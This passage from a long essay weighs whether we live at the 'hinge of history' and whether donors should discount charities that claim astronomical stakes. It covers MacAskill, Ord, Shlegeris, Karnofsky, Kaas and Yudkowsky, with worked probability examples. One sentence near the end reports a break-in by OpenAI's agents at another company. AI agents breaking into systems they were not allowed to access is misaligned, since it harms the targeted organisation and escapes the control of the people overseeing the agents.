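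So the size of the expected future doesn't show that we are almost certainly not at Parfit's hinge. That is less encouraging for donors than it sounds, because all the extra probability comes from the scenario in which everyone dies. There would be a million most influential people among the last 7.7 billion even if none of them could have prevented the end. If humanity has a long future, the chance of being in the top million is still 10⁻¹⁸ before we consider any evidence about when we live.

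### Do pivotal events come early?

MacAskill's prior treated every century as equally likely to be the most influential. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* argues at length that we live in a time of perils, objected that the probability should be lower for later centuries, because an early extinction or permanent lock-in of values would prevent a later one.

He illustrated this with Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. If you start by treating every constant rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and the event hasn't occurred in *n* periods, its chance in the next period is 1/(*n* + 2). Ord prefers a variant that gives more weight to very low and very high rates, which makes the chance 1/(2*n* + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a pivotal event in this one would be roughly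 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 4,000. But far more people live in a modern century than in an ancient one. Ord estimated that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so if you measure time in lives, the figures rise to 5% and 2.5%.

MacAskill replied that this rule gives strange results for other superlatives. The first person would have to think it 50% likely that nobody would ever be stronger, even if they expected billions of people to follow. The probabilities also needn't sum to 1. With exactly three people, they sum to 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12, or 3/4, although one of the three must be the strongest. The answer also depends on whether you start counting from, say, the first mammals or the industrial revolution.

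Ord agreed that he wouldn't use the rule for strength in a population of known size. He was applying it to events that can happen only once. He also objected that MacAskill's prior seemed to show, without any study of the dangers, that there was almost no chance of extinction or lock-in next century. Another commenter thought different priors suited different questions. For example, the first year in which anyone was called Steve probably comes early in history, but the year with the *most* Steves could come at any time.

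Much of the disagreement arises because the two figures are probabilities of different things. Ord's 5% is the chance of a pivotal event this century, while MacAskill's 10⁻¹⁸ is the chance that you are among the million most influential people. If the event happens this century and the top million are all alive now, they make up 1 in 8,000 of the world's population. Multiplying that by 5% gives you about a 1 in 160,000 chance of being one of them, which is close to the 1 in 77,000 from Mogensen's example. MacAskill accepted that earlier people might well be more influential, but thought Ord's prior favoured them too strongly.

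### The surprise of being early

In *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history* (2020), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris worked out what MacAskill's original assumptions implied about extinction. If humanity has the assumed 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years and every century is equally dangerous, the risk in each century must be below one in a billion. If the risk varies, no more than one century in a million can have a risk above about 0.1%. Shlegeris thought it more sensible to reason in the other direction, from the risk per century to how long humanity will last. If nuclear weapons alone bring a risk of 0.1% a century and later centuries are no safer, humanity probably won't last much beyond a thousand centuries.

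The revised paper doesn't assume a probability of lasting that long, and Shlegeris accepted that this objection doesn't apply to it. MacAskill answered the wider challenge by saying that his prior leaves open several possibilities besides a negligible risk or a short future. The risk might be higher now than later but harder to reduce, later people might find other ways to affect as much value, or most value might not lie in the future. He then updated away from the prior, far enough that he thought the case for caring about the long term still held. Thinking about the question had also led him to put the existential risk from nuclear war this century below 0.1%.

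Shlegeris's other objection is closer to Yudkowsky's reply about Earthlings. He argued that what ought to surprise us is living so *early*, and that once we accept this, living at an influential time isn't very surprising. The prior of 10⁻¹⁸ can be divided up in the same way as the leverage penalty was, on the assumption that the million most influential people are all alive today:

| Step | Probability | Bits |
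|---|---|---|
| Being among the first 10¹¹ of 10²⁴ people | 10⁻¹³ | 43 |
| Being one of the 8 billion of those now alive | 1 in 12.5 | 4 |
| Being in the top million of the 8 billion | 1 in 8,000 | 13 |

Anyone who expects a vast future and trusts their senses already accepts the first two steps, which account for 47 of the 60 bits. But the calculation assumes influence is concentrated near the beginning. Knowing you live early doesn't show that early people matter most, just as knowing you are an Earthling didn't show that a vast future depends on Earthlings.

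Shlegeris replied that we should judge that assumption as if we didn't know when we lived. Every civilisation starts small, when a single volcanic eruption might destroy it. If it later spreads across space, many of its parts will never be able to reach one another again, so no single disaster can destroy them all. It may also develop dangerous technology before the means to protect itself. None of this sounds extraordinary as a claim about civilisations in general. It becomes startling only when we add that we are in such a period, which we can check from when and where we live. This is a good reply to the tiny prior, but it doesn't rule out the rival explanations from the last section, that the future is short or that we are in a simulation.

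Karnofsky made a related point in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021). He thought humanity might develop the means to expand through the galaxy this century, and he had long distrusted that idea because it made our time so special. But the alternatives seemed strange to him too. If the expansion takes another 100,000 years, we still live in a thin slice of the galaxy's history, just before life from one planet fills it. Anyone who says it will never happen must be confident that humanity will die out or stop short, however long it has to try. The EA Forum's reference page *Hinge of history* lists Karnofsky, Parfit and Ord as open supporters of the hinge hypothesis.

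His argument works against someone who dismisses a vast future because it would make us special and assumes there is some ordinary alternative. It is weaker against someone who expects early extinction, because if humanity ends soon, our place among all humans isn't unusual. And the slower expansion, though remarkable, spreads the influence over a thousand centuries instead of one.

### This century, or the next hundred?

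MacAskill thought two unusual features of our period justified a major change from his prior. First, humanity lives on one planet, where a single disaster could reach everyone and people can communicate with almost anyone else in moments. Second, economic growth is extraordinarily fast. If the world economy grew by only 2% a year for 10,000 years, its output would reach 10¹⁹ times today's total for every atom in the galaxy. Since that can't happen, rapid growth must be brief. MacAskill thought the most influential time might well fall in such a period, because people then invent technologies fastest, including any that could settle humanity's fate.

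Both arguments favour the next few thousand years over the millions that follow, but they don't single out our own lifetimes. MacAskill thought people might stay mainly on Earth for tens of thousands of years. He thought even a civilisation spread across the solar system could be quite closely connected, since light crosses the asteroid belt in about an hour. He also argued that living on several planets would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence, which he considered a larger danger than asteroids.

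The Earthling argument has the same limit. If 10 billion people are born on Earth in each of the next hundred centuries, a trillion more people will have evidence as good as ours that they are Earthlings. We also know from our evidence that we live in the twenty-first century, but we can't learn from it whether this century matters more than the twenty-third.

Suppose you think there's a 10% chance that the most influential century is one of the next hundred. If you have no reason to prefer any of them, this one gets 0.1%, the bottom of MacAskill's range. To give it a higher chance than the other ninety-nine, you need evidence about our own time, such as how soon a dangerous technology will arrive and whether anyone can make it safer. According to OscarD, a writer on the EA Forum, the statistician Olle Häggström argued in 2025 that such evidence exists, because humanity has only recently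 ventured into space and may soon build advanced AI, and it wouldn't be surprising if the most influential time came close to milestones like these.

### Giving now or giving later

MacAskill thought that donors who care about the distant future should generally invest their money and let somebody better placed spend it later. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the return is one percentage point above the growth rate of the world economy, the fund's share of that economy also grows sevenfold. Waiting 200 years gives up very little of a future that could last billions of years. MacAskill also counted time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists as investment. 80,000 Hours' *The emerging school of patient longtermism* counts Benjamin Franklin as a possible forerunner of this approach.

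The main reason to expect later donors to do better is that influence has risen in the past. A well-educated European in 1600 believed witches could summon storms, thought women and people of other religions had a lower moral standing, and had never heard of most existential risks. MacAskill thinks that person would have done better to leave the money to us. The same holds, less clearly, for people in 1920 and 1970, since scientists didn't develop the idea of a nuclear winter until the 1980s. We should expect our successors to know more than we do. If you have a 60% chance of choosing the best use for some money and a later person has an 80% chance, passing it on is the better choice, even if a fifth of it is lost before they can spend it.

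There is little evidence for a steady rise in influence. OscarD observed that we have little reason to think the year 700 was more influential than 600, so the trend rests on only a few data points, such as the farming and industrial ages. Mogensen noted that the argument implies that we are more influential than all our predecessors, which is itself improbable if we are random members of the human race. Shlegeris accepted that influence was rising but doubted that it could keep rising for long, because the risk of extinction must fall close to zero for humanity to have a very long future.

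The line between spending and investing is also a problem. Mogensen asked what counts as an investment if using your *time* to recruit altruists does. The natural answer is any use of resources for a distant rather than an immediate benefit. But then all work to reduce existential risk is investment, and the advice to invest instead of funding it makes no sense.

This distinction matters because the prior would also count against waiting if it applied to investment. Someone who can multiply a gift by 17,000 by living 200 years earlier has a large advantage over nearly everyone who will ever live. Shlegeris concluded that a prior against our being unusually important is also a prior against patient giving. MacAskill's definition avoids this by excluding investment from influence. The leverage penalty has no such exemption, because it counts all the lives that depend on you, however your action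 affects them. A critic therefore can't use it to dismiss an existential-risk charity and then recommend a fund that would save astronomically many lives later.

In *We should act as if we live at the hinge of history* (2025), OscarD argued for acting soon even if this probably isn't the hinge. Saving our money may lose us the future if this is the hinge, whereas if it isn't, people will have a long time to start saving again after we spend. OscarD admitted that the second point is weaker if the hinge is only a few decades away, because we might then regret having spent the money, and that the argument lacks numbers. A reader added that no fund would ever grow large if each generation reasoned this way.

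As a rough calculation, suppose there is a 0.1% chance that this is the hinge, and that a dollar spent in 200 years does one unit of good. A dollar invested now and spent then would do 17,000 units. To match that, a dollar spent today would have to do 17 million units if this is the hinge. If the fund has only a 1% chance of surviving wars, thefts and changes of purpose, the figure falls to 170,000. If the chance that this is the hinge is also raised to 10%, it falls to 1,700. This leaves out diminishing returns, which favour spreading the money over time. The required figure depends heavily on the chance that this is the hinge, but both chances used here are far above 10⁻¹⁸.

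*Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, another essay on the forum, takes a position similar to OscarD's. It argues that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, regardless of the other 99%. The mugger could say the same about much smaller chances, so the strength of the essay's argument depends on the evidence for the 1%.

Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025), in *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?*, doubt that the concept is worth keeping. They tested six existing definitions and one of their own for whether each centres on human agency, bears on decisions and has consequences for the use of resources. None met all three criteria. They concluded that existential risks deserve urgent attention whether or not this is the most critical moment in history, and that people should study particular risks and decisions instead. That is sound advice for someone choosing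 between an existential-risk charity and a health charity, because a charity can do a great deal of good now even if many other times are more influential. But a donor deciding whether to give now or later still has to compare the present with later times when the money could be spent.

Donors can also prepare for a particular danger without spending everything now or saving for centuries. Ord gave the example of somebody who spends a decade on AI safety and later learns that a different part of the problem mattered more. Shlegeris took this risk as a reason to build a field of researchers who will be ready when the technology is closer. He distinguished building such a field from accumulating general resources for an unknown purpose, perhaps for billions of years.

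More recently, MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, cited the very rapid progress of AI and urged the effective altruism movement to work on making the transition to a society with artificial general intelligence go well. If that transition comes within a few decades and determines much of what follows, a fund that opens in 200 years will open too late to affect it.

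## Do ordinary facts about charities justify a similar penalty?

Even without considering her place in history, a donor can distrust a charity that claims to save 100,000 lives for a million dollars, because hardly any charity does nearly as well. Karnofsky turned this suspicion into a formal argument in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), a post aimed at people who multiply guesses together and treat the result as the expected value of a donation. Some of them had told him that charities working against human extinction must be the best, since "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

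Karnofsky objected that these donors ignored how reliable their estimates were, not that they maximised expected value. Suppose you can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but you guess wildly that giving the same $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. If you rank actions by raw estimates, without adjusting for their reliability, you should let the child drown.

### Estimates as measurements

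If one restaurant has three online reviews averaging 5 stars and another has 200 averaging 4.75, most people would trust the second more. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, allows for this by adding ten imaginary reviews, at the site's average score of 3.66, to each beer's real ones. By the same rule, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

Karnofsky treated an estimate of a charity's value in the same way, as a noisy measurement that you should combine with what you know about charities in general. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. In the simplest version, the prior is a normal distribution, or bell curve, of charities' values with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about one charity in six scores above 1. Somebody then estimates that a particular charity scores 10.

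The adjusted value is a weighted average of 0 and 10, with more weight on the less uncertain number. If the estimate's error has a standard deviation of *s*, the adjusted value is 10 ÷ (1 + *s*²).

| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

The answer falls halfway between the prior mean and the estimate when the estimate's error is as wide as the prior. If the error is so wide that the true value could easily be 0, the estimate makes almost no difference to the answer.

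Steven Kaas illustrated the same point with an imaginary Center for Inventing Metawidgets. Metawidgets have a 49.99% chance of being impossible, which makes the return on a donation 0, a 50% chance of being mildly useful, for a return of 1, and a 0.01% chance of curing lung cancer, for a return of 100. The expected return is 0.51, of which the cure contributes only 0.01. You then commission a study that gives the right answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the three answers at random. It reports a return of 100. That report is four times as likely if the cure is real as if it isn't, so the cure's contribution roughly quadruples, but the expected return rises only to 0.54. If three independent studies like this all reported 100, the likelihood ratio would be 64, and the cure would account for more than half the expected return.

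### When a higher estimate is worse news

Karnofsky also applied the formula to Pascal's mugging. Suppose the mugger's offer has an estimated value of X, but the estimate is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X. Karnofsky therefore gave the error a standard deviation of X. The adjusted value is then X ÷ (X² + 1), which is 0.5 when X is 1, 0.1 when X is 10 and 0.001 when X is 1,000. So the more people the mugger offers to save, the less reason you have to pay him. By contrast, someone who merely allowed a 99.99% chance that the estimate was worthless would value the offer at 0.0001X, which still grows without limit as X increases.

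A second post by Karnofsky, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, extends this to charities that a donor can investigate. If K independent, equally rough estimates all come to X, the adjusted value is X ÷ (1 + X²/K). When X is 10, the adjusted value is about 0.1 with one estimate, 0.4 with four and 5 with a hundred. Karnofsky concluded that when information is poor, donors should look for more ways to check a charity's claims instead of refining the estimate. If his own calculation had shown that mosquito nets save a life for a hundredth of a cent, he would have suspected a mistake.

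Toby Ord doubted that the error should grow as fast as the estimate, X. If it grew only with the square root of X, the adjusted value would be X ÷ (1 + X), which keeps rising towards 1. Karnofsky defended his assumption by arguing that a rough calculation has about the same chance of being entirely wrong whether the answer is 5 or 500. That is plausible for back-of-the-envelope guesses, but it means the penalty on very large claims depends on an assumption about errors and on the shape of the prior, not on Bayesian reasoning alone.

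### How sceptical is the prior?

The fullest reply is Kaas's *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, which MIRI commissioned and paid for in 2013. The person who supervised the work said Kaas was free to reach whatever conclusion seemed accurate, but MIRI had an obvious interest in the result.

Kaas first warned against counting the same scepticism twice. If the person making an estimate has already reduced it because high returns are rare, a donor who reduces it again for the same reason will make it too low. Karnofsky replied that he had never recommended making both reductions.

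Kaas's main objection was that Karnofsky's prior almost rules out excellent charities. Under the normal distribution, a score of 10 is about 10²² times less probable than a score of 0. If the prior and the error both have a standard deviation of 1, fewer than one estimate in a trillion should be as high as 10. Yudkowsky had argued that someone who gets such an estimate should suspect the assumptions instead of adjusting the estimate to 5.

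Carl Shulman, commenting on Karnofsky's second post, pointed out that a normal prior also conflicts with history. Vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. A normal distribution puts only one charity in tens of thousands more than four standard deviations above the mean, and one in hundreds of billions more than seven. Anyone who held that prior could not believe, even in hindsight, that smallpox vaccination had done a hundred times as much good as a charity at the 90th percentile, because a hoax would always be more likely.

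Karnofsky agreed that nobody should literally use a normal prior for lives saved. He thought one could defend a log-normal prior, in which each standard deviation multiplies the value by a fixed factor. Ord thought even that made successes like smallpox eradication too improbable. Karnofsky answered that the exact shape didn't matter much as long as the prior probability of having an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. He expected any reasonable prior that met this condition to support his conclusions, and any prior that didn't to have strange implications, such as that we should pay the mugger.

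A prior of 1/X, as in the leverage penalty, is exactly on the borderline.

### Asteroids and a one-in-a-million prior

Kaas assumed that each estimate was either correct or so wrong that the money would achieve nothing, to see how sceptical a prior has to be to outweigh the case for existential-risk charities.

Asteroids are the clearest case. An asteroid as large as the one linked to the dinosaurs' extinction hits Earth about once every hundred million years, so the risk is about one in a million per century. If such an impact would kill everyone, removing the risk for a century saves, in expectation, about 10⁴ of the people now alive and a millionth of humanity's future. Astronomers ruled out an imminent impact of this size for roughly $10⁸. Every $10,000 therefore saved, in expectation, about one person now alive and 10⁻¹⁰ of humanity's future.

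Kaas assumed that health aid saves a life for $1,000, so the same $10,000 would save ten people. The asteroid surveys do better if humanity's whole future is worth more than about ten times the lives of everyone alive today. Bostrom's cautious estimate is that there are 10¹⁶ lives to come. A 10⁻¹⁰ share of those is a million lives, so the surveys would match the aid even if the estimate had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right. No asteroid was on its way, so the surveys' value was in the chance that they would find one. Kaas expected later surveys to be worth less, and astronomers have already tracked about 90% of the largest asteroids.

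Kaas's other example was a conference talk in which Anna Salamon estimated that research on AI risk saved eight present lives per dollar. Even without counting future people, such research would match health aid if the estimate had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. Kaas conceded that the figure might be too high by a few orders of magnitude. Salamon's estimate is much less reliable than the asteroid estimate, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes comparable to the craters geologists can count.

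Kaas then tried a prior that passes Karnofsky's test. It assumes that every charity saves at least 10 lives per million dollars, and that the chance of a charity saving more than X lives per million is inversely proportional to X^1.5. This is a Pareto distribution, which economists often use to model large fortunes. Under this prior, one charity in a thousand saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, which is Kaas's figure for health aid, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. A charity that cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million for a billion dollars would reach 100,000 lives per million if 10¹⁶ lives were at stake.

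Kaas argued that odds of one in a million are easier to overcome than they sound. Most of those million charities aren't trying to save as many lives as possible, and a donor can exclude them by glancing at their aims. The donor also doesn't have to identify the single best charity, because a 1 in 100 chance of saving 100,000 lives is worth as much as the certainty of saving 1,000. So the evidence has to raise the probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, which takes a likelihood ratio of about 10,000, or 13 bits.

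The example is less favourable to existential-risk charities if the future is larger. With 10⁵² lives at stake, the same cut in risk would save 10⁴¹ lives per million dollars, which has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ under the Pareto prior. To match health aid, the charity's estimate would need a probability of only 10⁻³⁸, but raising the prior that far takes a likelihood ratio of 10²², or 73 bits of evidence. The required likelihood ratio grows with the square root of the claimed impact, so a donor who adopts this prior should be less impressed by a charity that cites Bostrom's largest estimate than by one that cites his smallest.

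### The charity doomsday argument

Shulman thought that priors like these led to an absurd conclusion, that humanity will almost certainly die out early or never spread through space. If humanity had a reasonable chance of avoiding both, some ways of spending money, such as tracking asteroids, would have to be immensely cost-effective, and these priors make it almost certain that none are.

Shulman called this the "charity doomsday argument". It infers the fate of the species directly from the performance of ordinary charities, without the premise about your place among all observers that Carter and Leslie's doomsday argument uses. Shulman saw no reason why a hunch about charities should determine what happens to the species. Someone with a normal or log-normal prior would have to keep believing the argument's conclusion even after watching spacecraft settle the galaxy, and would decide that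 they had gone mad or that somebody had faked the evidence.

Kaas made a similar point by imagining a magical coin that always lands heads if a vast future exists and people can save it, but is otherwise fair. If the coin landed heads dozens of times in a row, most people would start to change their minds. Forty heads would hardly affect a prior of 10⁻⁶⁰, so most people's priors can't be as low as the argument against existential-risk charities requires.

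Karnofsky was not persuaded, and answered that one can believe humanity has a good chance of a long future without believing that a donation to one of today's charities can improve that chance. The risk may already be low. Or it may be high, and reducing it may depend on many small contributions, on a charity that doesn't exist yet, or on projects that somebody was bound to fund anyway. The last possibility makes the asteroid example a weaker guide for donors, because a survey can be an excellent use of money even if it would be funded without a given donor's help. But the example still counts against a prior that rules out anybody's money having done so much good.

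### Karnofsky's answer

Karnofsky replied to Kaas at length in the comments. He wrote that he had always agreed with the claim in Kaas's title. In his view, the adjustment defeats the case for an existential-risk charity only if the charity relies on the size of the stakes and has no strong argument that it can make a difference.

He also said that Kaas had misread the prior, which applied to the merit of one action *relative to others*, not to the number of lives saved. Suppose action A has a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives, and action B has a 50% chance of saving one. Judged by expected lives saved, A looks better by a factor of about 10²⁰. But a donor might have overestimated A's chance of success, underestimated B, or left out some consequences of either. The donor can therefore doubt that A is 10²⁰ times better without finding any particular event incredible.

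Karnofsky suspected that people who rely on huge stakes tend to forget that ordinary good deeds have long-run effects too. A child who survives malaria goes on to work, teach and raise a family, which slightly changes the world that later generations inherit. The philosopher Nick Beckstead, commenting on the same article, thought that including such effects refuted the charity doomsday argument. If ordinary aid also shapes a vast future, then ordinary and existential-risk charities both have enormous expected value, and the ratio between them could be modest even if humanity is not doomed.

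Kaas had tried to calculate one of these effects. Saving lives increases economic growth, which might bring forward space settlement, and by one estimate each year of delay puts about one in 6.3 billion reachable galaxies permanently out of reach. Suppose a poor country of 100 million people brings settlement forward by a month. Saving one of its inhabitants then does as much for the future as cutting the risk of extinction by about 1 in 8 × 10¹⁸. At $1,000 per life saved, a billion dollars of aid does as much as cutting the risk by 1 in 8 trillion. A charity that cuts the risk by 1 in 100 million with the same money does about 75,000 times as much for the future.

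Speed may not be the most important effect, however. Growth could make the world safer by making it more stable, or more dangerous by producing new weapons before people learn to control them. Karnofsky believed that on balance it reduced the risk. If a billion dollars of aid cut the risk by even 1 in 10 billion, aid would come within a factor of a hundred of the charity, and nobody can measure an effect that small. Kaas answered that it would be a strange coincidence if the best way to save lives in poor countries were also the best way to keep humanity safe. That seems right, but it only gives a donor reason to expect some advantage from working directly on extinction, not an astronomical one.

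Karnofsky's last point was that a very low prior need not be a mistake, since a single observation can overcome it. If somebody announces a number picked at random between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰, we can believe them even though that number had a tiny prior probability. But this example supports Kaas as much as Karnofsky, because good evidence could overcome a charity's low prior too. The random number differs from the mugger's claim because people seldom lie about random numbers, while muggers have good reason to exaggerate.

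By the end, the two sides agreed that enormous stakes neither disqualify a charity nor show that it deserves support. Kaas accepted that donors have to compare the charities in the field, allow for organisations' optimism about themselves, and check that extra money wouldn't do harm. They still disagreed about how strong the case has to be and whether MIRI had made it. Karnofsky had argued elsewhere that MIRI's approach to AI might be dangerous.

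### How it differs from the leverage penalty

The leverage penalty rests on Hanson's counting argument, so it would apply even if every charity in history had exceeded its promises. Karnofsky based his discount on experience, because he thought that calculations had often predicted enormous benefits and that few of those benefits had appeared. He would have had no reason for the discount if such predictions had usually come true.

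For the same reason, the two penalties apply to different claims. Someone who offers to save one life for a hundredth of a cent claims hardly any leverage, but Karnofsky would be extremely suspicious of the offer. A president who could start a nuclear war has immense leverage, and we can know this without relying on a shaky estimate of a charity's effectiveness.

They also differ in size. The leverage penalty depends only on the number of people at stake, while Karnofsky's discount depends on how rough the estimate is. His discount is almost zero for precise estimates but can be harsher than the leverage penalty for rough ones. The table shows how the expected benefit of a very large claim changes if the claim becomes a hundred times larger and the evidence gets no better.

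| Prior | Change in expected benefit |
|---|---|
| Complexity penalty alone | Rises almost a hundredfold |
| Leverage penalty | Stays the same |
| Kaas's Pareto distribution | Falls to a tenth |
| Karnofsky's normal distribution, with the error as large as the estimate | Falls to a hundredth |

For a donor, the most important difference between the leverage penalty and Karnofsky's discount is what evidence can overcome them. The fact that we live on Earth now offsets most of the leverage penalty on a vast future. It doesn't reduce Karnofsky's discount, because all the disappointing charities he based it on were also run by people living on Earth. Only evidence about the charity itself can reduce that discount, and it should come from independent sources.

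His own example contrasted mosquito nets with deworming. Several randomised trials and national campaigns had found that nets reduce deaths, which people record fairly reliably, whereas few studies connected deworming to better health. An existential-risk charity can't produce that kind of record, but it can offer evidence for each step of its argument, such as that the danger is physically possible or that others have used its earlier work. As Kaas noted, strong evidence for one step is of limited use if the others remain uncertain. For example, surveying an asteroid's orbit ten times wouldn't show that anyone could deflect it.

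### Later work, and later grants

Karnofsky's argument is closely related to the optimiser's curse, the tendency of whichever option looks best to be worse than it looks. Suppose a hundred charities are all average, and somebody estimates each one's value with a random error of one standard deviation. The highest estimate will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, entirely because of that error. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discusses Karnofsky's remedy alongside one by Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI before he joined Karnofsky's later organisation. The essay points out that informal judgement has the same problem. A funder who compares opportunities by how good they feel is still uncertain, may still be biased, and still picks the one that seems best.

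GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* takes the scepticism further than the 2011 posts did. If two actions have the same probability of success after you adjust for your prior and your uncertainty, it recommends more hesitation about the one whose reasoning you trust less. It therefore rejects simply choosing the action with the highest adjusted expected value. A donor who follows this advice might turn down an existential-risk charity whose expected value was still the highest after every adjustment, which the 2011 argument gave her no reason to do.

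In practice, Karnofsky and his colleagues became more interested in existential risk. In 2011 he was sceptical of claims such as a "1% chance of saving the world". In the same discussion, Amodei doubted that he would ever have to choose in practice between an existential-risk charity and one that fought poverty, because most of the proposed dangers were too distant or too poorly understood for donors to act on. By 2013 GiveWell was investigating the subject. Its *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013) records staff asking Shulman how likely such catastrophes were and how much future generations matter.

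That research project within GiveWell became a separate funder, Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky led as chief executive for some years. It began funding work on AI safety in 2015. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had directed more than $4 billion in grants from its main donors to health, farm animals, AI and other causes. It also said that formal cost-effectiveness analysis is less useful for goals such as reducing the risk of bioterrorism. For those grants, it sets intermediate goals and ranks the options by judgement. This is close to what Karnofsky recommended in 2011, but the organisation now applies it to the kind of charity that people had thought his argument ruled out.

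The funder has also changed its mind about how efficient philanthropy is. In 2011, Karnofsky was sceptical partly because he believed donors would already have found most opportunities as good as the ones people described to him. Kaas answered that AI risk was an exception, because it was so hard to think about that a real opportunity could go unnoticed. In its 2025 statement, the funder says good opportunities often go unfunded in every field, since most donors follow their personal interests and get little feedback on results.

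Such opportunities may become scarcer. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the funder's chief executive expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American giving if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. The funder already supports Redwood Research, which received a $36 million grant and helped investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents at another company. Outsiders can examine such an investigation, so it gives donors some of the evidence Karnofsky asked for, though it can't show how much the group has reduced the risk of extinction.

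Coefficient Giving kept funding ordinary aid while it paid for this work. In August 2026 it made its largest grant yet for mosquito nets. In October it promised the Against Malaria Foundation part of what it earns from AI and biosecurity companies, according to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

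## Is it a mistake to apply the penalty to real charities?

In a parenthesis in *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky says that applying the leverage penalty to real charities is "probably a bad idea", but he doesn't explain why. In the surrounding sentence, he only reminds anyone who tries it anyway that most of the improbability comes from being an Earthling. The rest of the post and his other writing from 2013 to 2017 contain several possible reasons, some much better than others.

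The penalty barely lowers the estimated chances of a well-supported charity if the donor also counts the evidence that she lives on Earth. But she may mistakenly judge the charity on all her evidence and then lower her estimate again because the stakes are so large. Yudkowsky's warning makes most sense as a prediction that people would make this mistake.

### Numbers small enough for ordinary reasoning

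Yudkowsky wanted a penalty because expected values stop converging when payoffs can be as large as a googolplex. He didn't see this problem with 10⁸⁰ lives. If the number of lives has a fixed limit, the sum over hypotheses is finite, and the complexity penalty is enough to deal with muggers, as it was when the offer was a googol lives. The complexity penalty is much smaller for an existential-risk charity, because its claims about the future rely mostly on physics and astronomy that we already accept.

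So a donor doesn't need the leverage penalty to keep her sums finite. But that removes only one reason to adopt it, since Hanson's counting argument holds for any finite population. Finite sums can also lead to absurd conclusions. The stranger in Balfour's pub needed only 10¹⁶ future lives to persuade Pascal to buy him a pint. Yudkowsky answered that people in our position should expect to find much better chances than that. This is a claim about which opportunities exist, and it doesn't follow from the size of the numbers.

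### People who think they are saving the world

He also complained about sceptics who tell a donor to count herself among the many deluded people who think they are important, and then dismiss her evidence because deluded people have evidence too. He called this group of deluded people an inescapable reference class.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison with doubting that you are an Earthling was weak, but his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) has a better one, with dreaming. People who are dreaming usually think they are awake. Suppose that a third of all the moments at which people think they are awake occur in dreams. If you could consider only the fact that you think you are awake, you would have to give yourself a 33% chance of being asleep now. Nobody reasons like that, because waking life has many features that dreams lack, and you can notice the difference when you are awake even if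 dreamers can't. This is a good argument against any rule that forbids you to use evidence beyond your membership of a group.

But the group's record still matters. If one in 10,000 people who believed they were saving the world was right, a donor should start with odds of about 10,000 to one against any such claim and look for evidence that the mistaken ones hardly ever had. An asteroid orbit that an astronomer has published and rival observatories have confirmed probably qualifies, while a preacher's vision of the date of the apocalypse doesn't.

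### The case for modesty

People who favour modesty don't have to forbid evidence either. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of another person who is equally well placed to judge. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have heard all of each other's arguments. Adam thinks there is an 80% chance that a certain tree is an oak, and Beatrice thinks there is a 40% chance. An outsider who knows nothing about trees should say 60%, because over thousands of such disputes, averaging the two estimates will produce smaller errors than siding with either person. Lewis thinks Adam should say 60% too. Adam can't appeal to the leaf shapes that convinced him, because his 80% already takes them into account.

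The advantage of averaging guesses grows with the number of people. If their errors are independent, the average of 100 guesses is typically ten times closer to the truth than a single guess. When experts have studied a question for years, Lewis would give their view nearly all the weight. To justify overruling them, you have to show both that they are biased and that your own judgment is better, because amateurs often have the same biases and less knowledge.

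Someone with new evidence may be ahead of the experts. But most people who believe this about themselves are wrong, often because the experts have already seen the evidence and found it weak. Lewis's test is to make the evidence public and see whether the experts change their minds.

Modesty doesn't put a charity in an inescapable reference class, because the charity can get out by persuading people. Modesty can even help a charity. If two equally well-informed people put a danger at 20% and 0.1%, splitting the difference gives about 10%, so the believer halves her estimate while the sceptic raises his a hundredfold. This calculation doesn't depend on the number of lives at stake. Yudkowsky also kept modesty separate from the leverage penalty.

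Choosing which experts to defer to is hard. People who study a particular catastrophe are more likely than others to have been worried about it before they started, while people who work in the industry that might cause it have reasons to play it down. A donor who defers to only one of these groups has already made much of the judgement she was trying to avoid by being modest about her own views.

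### The fan fiction writer

*Hero Licensing* (Yudkowsky, 2017) replies to the modest view with a dialogue set in 2010. Yudkowsky's younger self is writing a Harry Potter story and gives it a 10% chance of extraordinary success, which includes becoming the most-reviewed of more than 500,000 stories on a fan fiction site. A critic called Pat Modesto thinks this is ridiculous. He sets aside 99% of the stories as poor or uninspired, which leaves 5,000 rivals. He generously assumes that Yudkowsky can reach the top tenth of those, which gives him a 1 in 500 chance of being the best. Pat then lowers this to 1 in 1,000 to allow for other sites. By 2014, when Yudkowsky wrote most of the dialogue, the story had succeeded on the scale he describes.

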